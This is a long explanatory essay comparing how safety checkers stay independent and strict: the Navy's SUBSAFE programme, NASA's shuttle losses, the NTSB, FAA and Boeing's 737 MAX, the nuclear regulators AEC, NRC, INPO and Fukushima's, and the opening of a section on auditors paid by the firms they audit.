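Science corrects an error much more thoroughly when the error becomes famous. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and others that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal retracted part of it in 2004 and the rest in 2010. In one study of citations to the paper, 38% of those from 2005 to 2010 mentioned a retraction, as did 72% of those from 2011 to 2018. Science does correct itself when many people care about the answer, though even in this case the full retraction took twelve years. For an ordinary paper that few people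 read closely, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that someone may find the error, and that most of those who later cite the paper will not mention it.

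## What keeps safety programmes strict when accidents become rare?

An error in a scientific paper may do no harm for years, but an error on a submarine, a spacecraft or an airliner can kill everyone aboard within minutes. The organisations that run these craft therefore pay people to look for faults before anything goes wrong. When this work succeeds and accidents become rare, it becomes harder to defend, because managers see its cost every day but hardly ever see the accidents it prevents.

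### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the USS *Thresher*, a new American nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive off New England with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed, and seawater sprayed electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air pipes.

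The submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. They found that about 14% were substandard. If the untested joints were no better, the *Thresher* went to sea with more than 400 bad ones. The Navy therefore had a warning, but nobody with the power to hold the ship in port acted on it.

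The Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, 54 days after the loss of USS *Thresher*. SUBSAFE certifies only that a submarine will keep the sea out and that the crew can recover and surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* argues that this narrow scope made the programme's strictness easier to accept, because the extra work applies only to parts that could sink the submarine.

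### Evidence, authority and audits

The Navy certifies a submarine based on "objective quality evidence", which means facts about the work that someone else can verify, such as a test result or a signed record of a weld. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however skilled the welder. It also does not accept an estimated probability of failure, because usually nobody can verify one. The shipyard therefore has to prove that a joint is good, rather than the inspector having to prove that it is bad.

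Three offices share authority over each submarine. A programme manager answers for cost and schedule, but may choose only among designs that a separate technical office has approved. A safety office audits everyone's compliance. Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence for certification to a senior official, with the other two offices present. Any of the three offices can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem. The technical and safety offices do not answer for the schedule, but they are not independent of the Navy, since all three offices belong to the same naval command.

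SUBSAFE auditors examine the shipyards, offices and headquarters as well as the submarines. A typical team has 20 to 30 members, and Leveson says about four-fifths of them come from other SUBSAFE sites. These members know where shipyard workers are tempted to take shortcuts, though they may also overlook the same problems as the people they audit.

Every year, headquarters staff from apprentices to admirals attend training about the *Thresher*. According to Sullivan, they watch a film, listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and are reminded that people were dying as it happened.

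SUBSAFE still became less strict over time. In 1984, after 21 years without losing a certified submarine, the Navy ordered a review of the whole programme. The reviewers found that success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up the separate safety office in 1985. In 1986 it extended its audits, which had covered only individual submarines, to every level of the organisation. Much of the structure that people now credit for SUBSAFE's success was therefore added about twenty years after the programme began.

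### The record so far

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, by Sullivan's count (Leveson lists 15), or about one every three years. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men, was not certified. Leveson explains that the Navy had been in a hurry to return it to service, so it had shortened the overhaul and put off the SUBSAFE inspections. One of the submarine's own torpedoes probably exploded, and Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. Even if that is right, the perfect record excludes the *Scorpion* because the Navy's leaders chose to let it sail uncertified.

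The record is impressive even with the *Scorpion* included. Leveson's list has three losses between 1945 and 1963, or one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have lost about ten more submarines by 2026, so luck probably doesn't explain why it lost only one. But better designs and navigation may explain part of the improvement. Britain's smaller fleet, which SUBSAFE does not cover, has lost no submarine at sea since 1951.

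More direct evidence came in 2005, when the USS *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain at speed. One sailor died, but the hull did not flood and the submarine got home under its own power. SUBSAFE does not certify the crew's navigation. In the autumn of 2026, the Navy removed all three top officers of another submarine, the USS *South Dakota*, after a reported grounding, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Removes Command Triad From Attack Sub After a Reported Grounding* (2026).

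For 32 years, the chief metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that the false results covered about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy and affected 30 submarines. A laboratory employee exposed the fraud in 2017 after finding altered test cards. Signed test records can be verified only if someone occasionally repeats the tests, because false records can look like objective evidence.

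In 2024 a shipyard in Virginia reported that some of its welders had knowingly broken procedure. Their bad welds were on 26 ships, according to *Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard* (2024). The Maritime Executive's *At Least One Carrier and Two Subs Affected* reports that the Navy secretary told Congress none of the bad welds affected safety.

The latest outside review, the Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), concluded that the Navy was effectively overseeing maintenance of the three submarines it examined, a small sample chosen from those in port. It also reports that in June 2023 a squadron rated SUBSAFE work on the USS *New Hampshire* below standard and listed six deficiencies, two of which the crew had to correct before sailing again. The crew dealt with all six on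 time.

### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets on a cold morning. Seven more astronauts died in February 2003 when *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit the shuttle's wing during launch.

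After *Challenger*, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA opened an office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how safety staff at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee, even after Congress's auditors objected in 1990. NASA also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% during the 1990s, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, and passed much of the inspection work to its main contractor.

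The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the *Challenger* disaster and called the process behind it the "normalization of deviance". The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings or foam to hit the spacecraft. When each problem first occurred, engineers analysed the damage and decided that the shuttle could tolerate it. After that, they expected some damage and no longer saw it as a breach of the design. Slightly worse damage then seemed only a little beyond what had already proved safe. Managers approved each flight by comparing the latest damage with damage on earlier flights instead of with the original specification.

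In October 2002, for example, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster rocket. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers gave the problem a lower classification than earlier foam losses from the same spot and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after *Columbia*'s flight. Each decision seemed reasonable by itself, so nobody had to break a rule or think they were gambling. The board's account is not independent support for Vaughan's theory, though, because she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

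The engineers' reasoning went wrong because a run of safe flights is weak evidence about a rare danger. If a flaw gave each flight a 1% chance of disaster, NASA would still have a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely, as it did before *Challenger*, and a 42% chance of completing 87, as it did between the two accidents. Near misses provide more information because they are more common than disasters. In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes research on organisations that run dangerous systems with very few errors. When these organisations stop finding near misses, they take it as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.

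The Columbia board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. A submarine programme manager needed the approval of two other offices to relax a requirement, while NASA waived requirements more easily. The shuttle programme controlled its own engineers and safety staff. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said in Warwick's report. The Navy trained its people on its own lost submarines, and its nuclear propulsion branch had taught more than 5,000 of them about the *Challenger* accident. NASA had no comparable training on any of its accidents.

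The board chose organisations with excellent records and asked how they differed from NASA. This method would miss an organisation that had a separate safety office and annual training but suffered a disaster anyway. Spaceflight may also be harder to make safe than the work those organisations did. NASA managed the shuttle like a routine transport service, but the board considered it an experimental vehicle.

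### Investigators who do not regulate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes American aviation safety rules, certifies aircraft and employs air traffic controllers, so its own mistakes may contribute to a crash. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. The NTSB began work in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Congress cut those ties in 1974 because it believed no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from all others, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. That same year, Congress also took nuclear regulation away from the agency that promoted nuclear power.

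The NTSB determines the cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them (CBS News, *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*). It can criticise the regulator, the FAA, in public. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Within weeks the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times at that airport since October 2021. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

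The president nominates the NTSB's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The law lets the president remove them only for stated faults (for-cause protection). In May 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, and experts could not remember a similar earlier firing, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). In March 2026 the administration dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the board member on the scene after the Washington collision. The Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026) reports that the White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing meetings, and that Inman denied them all and called his removal a "political hit job".

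In June the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Two months later another vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced his retirement, which would leave three members unless someone else took a seat by 2 October (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). The dismissals do not show that anyone has altered a finding. But many of the board's investigations concern federal employees, such as the Army crew and the air traffic controllers in the Washington collision, and the president, who heads the government that employs them, has now removed two of the people who judge such cases.

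The FAA has always been less independent, because it is part of a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Its administrator has a five-year term, but Michael Whitaker left in January 2025 after about fifteen months. Bryan Bedford, who had run a regional airline, took over that July.

### Why pilots report to NASA

Crashes are now too rare for investigators to learn everything they need to know from them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier the crew of another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines received no warning.

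The FAA started collecting reports of such incidents in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the FAA has paid NASA to collect them instead, because NASA has no power over pilots. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in a form with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may telephone with questions. They then send back the strip and delete anything that could identify the person, so nobody can later get the name from NASA.

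The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it still will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and the pilot has had no other in the past five years. People have sent in more than two million reports. The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report, but they can reveal a confusing chart or procedure before it causes a fatal accident.

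### How delegation failed in the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's new engines had changed how it handled at steep angles, so Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

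The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it has long authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these employees, and they reported to its engineers. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. Fewer than fifty FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, which congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. They had to take their complaints to Boeing, whereas pilots could report their mistakes to NASA.

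Boeing made the software much more powerful during flight testing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change, and that key FAA engineers did not know about it. The FAA had delegated so much of the work that it could no longer tell which parts needed its attention.

The FAA understood the danger after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the aircraft might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA had already reminded pilots of an emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came three months after the estimate. Most other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

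A December 2020 law required manufacturers to tell the FAA about such software, gave the FAA a say in who acts on its behalf, and forbade companies to interfere with those people. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and investigators could find no record of the removal. On a submarine, the missing record would have been enough to stop certification. The NTSB blamed failures in Boeing's training and supervision and criticised the FAA's oversight.

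The FAA limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. Since 2019 it had also inspected each new one itself before delivery. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to approve some of them again, in alternate weeks.

### Testing the rival explanations

Many writers credit SUBSAFE's success to the memory of the *Thresher* and the separate authority of its checkers. But the Navy also had a narrow technical task, a single customer and a large budget, which may also have contributed. The other cases help test these explanations, although four cases are too few to separate five possible causes.

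| | Narrow task? | Single customer? | Money | Who could say no | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE since 1985 | Yes | Yes | Fairly secure | Separate technical and safety offices | No certified submarine lost |
| Space shuttle, 1986–2003 | No | Yes | Cut by 40% in the 1990s | Safety staff whom the programmes funded | *Columbia* |
| US passenger airlines, 2010–2024 | No | No | Varied | An outside regulator | No crash that killed more than one person |
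| 737 MAX certification | No | No | Ample | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Two crashes |

A safety programme does not need a narrow task to stay strict. Airlines became very safe even though their safety depends on weather, mechanics, pilots and controllers at hundreds of airports. A narrow task is also not enough to keep a programme strict, since the task of SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, was just as narrow in 1984, when the Navy found that the programme had become lax.

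Having only one customer can help keep a manufacturer strict about safety, but it does not guarantee safety, and industries with many customers can also be safe. A submarine's only customer can refuse to accept it if it is badly built, and the shipyard has nobody else to sell it to. NASA was also the shuttle's only customer, but two shuttles were lost in accidents. Airlines compete for passengers and buy aircraft from competing manufacturers, yet MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites both airlines and the nuclear submarine force as unusually safe.

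Money is a more serious rival explanation. The Columbia board thought that SUBSAFE was fairly immune to budget pressure, and NASA's cuts removed many experienced people. But Boeing made a profit of more than $10 billion in 2018, so an organisation with plenty of money can still check badly. The submarine force has also often been short of people and shipyards. Sullivan warned Congress in 2003 that cuts were threatening the Navy's ability to oversee the work. According to a U.S. Navy briefing, the Navy wrote rules for qualifying additional firms when submarine yards ran out of capacity in 1996. It lost 15,000 days of submarine operations to maintenance delays over a decade, at a cost of about $3.4 billion (Peck, 2026, *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*). These delays show that SUBSAFE has kept its record without ample resources, though they do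 not prove that the Navy put safety before speed. Who controls the money may matter more than how much there is, since NASA's safety staff depended on the managers whose work they checked.

The evidence that remembering an accident keeps a safety programme strict is weaker than often assumed. The Navy still remembered the *Thresher* in 1984, and NASA still remembered *Challenger* when it lost *Columbia* in 2003. Retelling the story of an accident probably helps most when it teaches people to recognise the early signs of the same mistake. The Navy may soon depend more on retelling, because *We Will Never Forget* (Demo, 2026) notes that first-hand accounts of the *Thresher*'s loss are dwindling. *USS Thresher Legacy with Model Dedication* (Myles, 2026) quotes a message in which the leaders of a Navy office that supervises shipbuilding warned their whole command against complacency while acknowledging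 the pressure to work faster.

There is stronger evidence for separate authority, because the FAA made checking at Boeing less independent and many of the company's checkers then felt pressure from their managers. But separate authority cannot explain all of SUBSAFE's record, since the Navy went 22 years without losing a certified submarine before it opened the separate safety office.

The Navy also acted on bad news without waiting for a certified submarine to sink. After the review that began in 1984, it created a new office and let auditors examine its headquarters. NASA had a similar chance in 1999, when a team it appointed warned that the shuttle programme was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. NASA formed a second team to plan improvements, but the Columbia board found the same communication problems four years later.

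## Can the body that promotes nuclear power also police it?

NASA's safety staff got their money from the programmes they checked, but they had no duty to promote them. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), however, had to promote nuclear power as well as check its safety. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors and required the AEC both to encourage those companies and to keep their reactors safe. The AEC also ran the nuclear weapons programme.

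Combining the jobs made some sense at first. Hardly anyone outside the government understood reactors, and a bad accident could have ended the industry that the AEC was trying to start. But the commissioners also feared being too strict. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) quotes one commissioner's 1955 warning that "unnecessary regulation" could end nuclear power before it got started.

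The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said they had too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Before the safety review was finished, the AEC's chairman had promised to attend the groundbreaking. The commission granted the permit. Ten years later a fault in the cooling system melted some of the fuel, but no radiation escaped.

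In the 1960s the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, so the workload per employee rose about fourfold. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. Power companies complained about the delays, while critics said the AEC was lax. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's researchers testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems would work, and that their superiors had discouraged them from saying so.

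In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. It gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the promotion of nuclear power to a new agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC's five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, so the new law did not immediately change how people worked. Longstreth and colleagues report that in 1979 a presidential commission still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top".

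### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

That commission investigated an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the reactor's core melted, but very little radiation escaped.

The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators stopped the leak in time. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

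The NRC responded by stationing inspectors permanently at every plant, and it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In December 1979 the power companies also founded a checker of their own, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

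About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies, who know what good work looks like and take ideas home with them. They watch people at work and compare the plant with the best in the industry rather than with the NRC's minimum rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year it shows the ratings to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know its rating. INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses and sends out the kind of warning that Three Mile Island never received before its accident.

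Poor ratings also cost the companies money, because the mutual insurer that covers their plants takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires the companies to belong to INPO.

The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, sums up why the companies accepted all this. After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no operating licences to any company until February 1980. Since 1975, federal law had also required every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at any other owner's plant. The companies had little to lose by sharing what they knew, because most were regional monopolies and did not compete for customers. They also trusted INPO to keep its reports secret, and in 1992 a public interest group lost a lawsuit seeking some that the NRC held. Writers on AI policy sometimes suggest a similar body for frontier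 developers, but these companies do compete for customers, and critics doubt comparisons between AI and nuclear power in general.

Persuasion by INPO did not always work. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping in the control room, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote a harsh letter about the company's recovery plan, and its two top executives soon left. Rees argued that INPO's private pressure worked partly because companies feared what the NRC would do if that pressure failed.

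Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The NRC became stricter over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to INPO. Both organizations missed a dangerous fault at Davis-Besse, where repair workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but let the plant run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the company the cost. The NRC had by then been legally separate from the promoters of nuclear power for 27 years.

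### Fukushima

Japan did not separate regulation from promotion. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the ministry of economy and trade, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved back and forth between the two roles. A second body was supposed to double-check the agency's work but had few staff and little authority.

In 2000 an inspector who had worked at the Fukushima Daiichi plant told the ministry that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had falsified safety records. Officials gave his name to TEPCO and left the investigation largely to the company. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) describes the regulators as having effectively allowed the plant to police itself.

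On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The water knocked out most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Japan's parliament set up an inquiry into the Fukushima accident that was independent of the government and could demand documents. Chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, it interviewed more than 1,100 people and in July 2012 called the accident "profoundly manmade". It found that TEPCO and the safety agency had both known since 2006 that the plant could lose all power if a tsunami rose above the level of the site. The agency let TEPCO delay protective work and did not tell the public. Regulators had earlier decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, and had asked the companies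 to write the justification. The agency also knew about American measures for such an emergency but never passed them on.

The inquiry concluded that the companies had captured their regulators. They had lobbied together to delay or weaken new rules, fearing that stricter ones would force plants to close or strengthen lawsuits against them. The regulators also knew less about reactors than the companies did and depended on them for information. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the company gave the agency that figure only four days before the disaster. This case meets Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture more clearly than most.

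A captured regulator left safety to the judgement of each company, but it did not make a meltdown inevitable. The Onagawa plant had the same regulator, was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of similar height, yet it shut down safely. Its owner, a different company, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. Onagawa also weakens Kurokawa's suggestion, in the English edition of the report, that the deepest causes lay in Japanese habits such as obedience. Critics complained that blaming a whole culture excused the people who had made the decisions.

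The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old agency in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms with parliament's consent. It belongs administratively to the environment ministry, and its staff are not supposed to return to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 it absorbed a technical organisation to rely less on the companies' expertise.

The authority required every existing reactor to meet its new standards before restarting. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, for a reactor at Tsuruga that might stand on an active fault. The authority has also come under pressure. In 2023 its members voted four to one for rules that would allow some reactors to run for more than sixty years, and parliament moved the legal limit on a reactor's lifetime to a law that the economy ministry administers.

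### The American regulator since 2025

In the United States, President Donald Trump brought the promoters and the regulator closer together on 23 May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. He ordered the NRC to rewrite all its regulations, to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and to create a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the military has already tested, reviewing them only for new risks.

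Trump criticised the NRC for not "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy". Congress had given the job of promotion to another agency in 1974, but in 2024 it had moved somewhat closer to Trump's view by passing a bipartisan law requiring the NRC to recognise the benefits of nuclear power in its mission statement.

An earlier order, from February 2025, required the NRC to send its important draft rules to the White House before publishing them. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) says the president decides if the two sides cannot agree. The 20 finished reviews took about 63 days on average, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). The average rises to 70 days with the four reviews that were still open on 1 September, one of them after 358 days. The longest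 finished review, at 211 days, held up a rule meant to make fusion machines easier to license, so the reviews can also slow the president's own programme.

On 13 June 2025 the White House sent an email dismissing Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. He said the dismissal was illegal because the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on such dismissals has since weakened that argument.

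Three NRC officials told Camacho that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Department of Energy or the White House. A Department of Energy lawyer sits on a committee that steers the NRC's reforms. David Wright, who then chaired the NRC, told senators that the lawyer had expected the NRC to "rubber-stamp" reactors the department had approved, and said he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting says Wright misdescribed the proposal and that it was for the two agencies to do their reviews at the same time.

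The NRC lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Bradley Crowell, a Democratic commissioner, who told Congress in May 2026 that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks". In February the NRC (2026) announced that it would reorganise into separate branches for new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. Each would handle both licensing and inspection, to give the agency "a single point of accountability". This should improve coordination, but it may put inspectors under managers with licensing deadlines to meet.

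That same month the NRC's staff proposed cutting the hours of routine reactor inspections by 38% and of security inspections by about half, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). Nilsen reports that one senior official told staff some of these inspections were finding few problems because the companies had taken charge of them. The official may be right, but companies may also behave well because they expect inspectors. By May the NRC (2026) was listing a "rebalanced" inspection programme among the year's achievements.

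The agency has not done everything Trump asked. He had called it unscientific to assume that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop a requirement based on that assumption, that plants keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". But it kept the assumption itself and rejected a safe threshold, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, approved of the science but said the new rule would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save companies money, The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports.

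In October the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from the Department of Energy and the military. After objections, it added a statement that its safety standards still apply. In November it set strict deadlines for hearings at which members of the public contest a licence, but dropped two of its proposed restrictions, including limits on who may represent people without a lawyer (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)). It also issued a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the body the AEC overruled on Fermi 1. The committee would no longer review licence renewals automatically or be able to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections arrive by 17 December (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)). The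 committee's chairman supports the change.

### Lost independence or overdue reform?

Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. Stephen Burns, another chairman from those years, was more cautious. He told Camacho that the White House reviews had made the NRC less transparent, but he approved of its plan for working with other departments on new designs. Ho Nieh, the current chairman, rejects the criticism. In *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, he told Murphy (2026), "We make and we own our regulatory decisions."

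Some reformers say the NRC never had the kind of independence its defenders describe. Stein points out in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that presidents have always chosen its members, often to make the rules stricter or looser. Stein's stronger complaint is that since 2019 the commissioners have taken 270 days on average to vote on their staff's proposals, though their own procedures allow at most 60.

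The reformers also accuse the NRC of overcorrecting after Three Mile Island. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence. The second, which got its permit five years before the accident, took thirteen. In a 1994 survey funded by power companies, 41% of plant employees said the NRC had retaliated when someone refused its requests. If such treatment made nuclear power more expensive, people burned more coal and gas instead. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, so a regulator that wrongly blocks reactors can also cause deaths.

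But regulation was not the only obstacle. American companies had stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the accident. In his order, Trump complains that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Yet the NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018. Companies finished two, years late and far over budget, abandoned two during construction and never started the other ten. Cheap natural gas and construction problems probably explain more of this than slow licensing does, although safety rules can also raise the cost of building a reactor after it is licensed.

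An agency can be too slow under one president and too obedient under the next. The critics and the reformers could therefore both be right, and their claims need to be tested separately.

Burns suggests judging the NRC's independence by how it handles designs that the Department of Energy or the military has already approved. If NRC reviewers asked fewer questions and required fewer changes than they do for comparable designs that come straight from companies, that would suggest the NRC was less independent. Approving every design would prove little, because the designs might be good. Researchers could also compare the drafts the NRC sends to the White House with the rules it later publishes. Both tests need open records, and Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, complains that the NRC has stopped publishing some of its commissioners' votes (American Nuclear Society's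 *Nuclear EOs* (2026)).

On the question of overcorrection, Lyman calls the present policy an experiment. If licences come quickly and companies still don't build, the NRC was not the main obstacle. The NRC issued construction permits for at least three advanced reactors in 2026. A building boom would be harder to interpret, because data centres have increased demand for electricity and the government is paying for some of the new reactors. Comparing the cost of similar reactors built under the old and new rules would be more informative.

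The effect on safety will be the hardest to measure. Fewer inspections will find fewer faults even if plants get worse, so the useful figures are those that don't depend on inspectors, such as emergency shutdowns, failures of safety equipment and workers' radiation doses. Waiting for accidents would take too long. Suppose each of the roughly 95 American reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, and that weaker regulation raises that chance tenfold. The country would still have a 62% chance of going five years without a meltdown.

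## Can an auditor be honest when the audited firm pays?

American power companies pay for INPO, the body that inspects their nuclear plants, but no single company can dismiss the inspectors over a bad rating. Financial auditors, who check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, are in a weaker position because the company usually chooses them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again the next year.

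Some companies hired auditors long before any law required it, because people who cannot inspect a company's books are more willing to invest if someone they trust has done so. But a company with something to hide has the least reason to hire one. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress considered using government auditors. At a hearing in 1933, a senator asked who audited the auditors, and Arthur Carter, who represented New York's accountants, replied, "Our conscience." Congress instead passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that required companies selling shares to the public to have independent accountants certify their accounts.

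It made sense for the company to pay. An audit benefits all the shareholders, but no single shareholder would pay for a report that the others could read for free. If the company pays, they all share the cost. But in practice, the managers who had prepared the accounts usually chose the auditor.

### How Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts

Arthur Andersen founded his accounting firm in Chicago in 1913. According to a story the firm often repeated, a railway executive soon demanded that he approve flattering accounts, and Andersen answered that there was not enough money in Chicago to make him do it. He lost the client, which went bankrupt a few months later.

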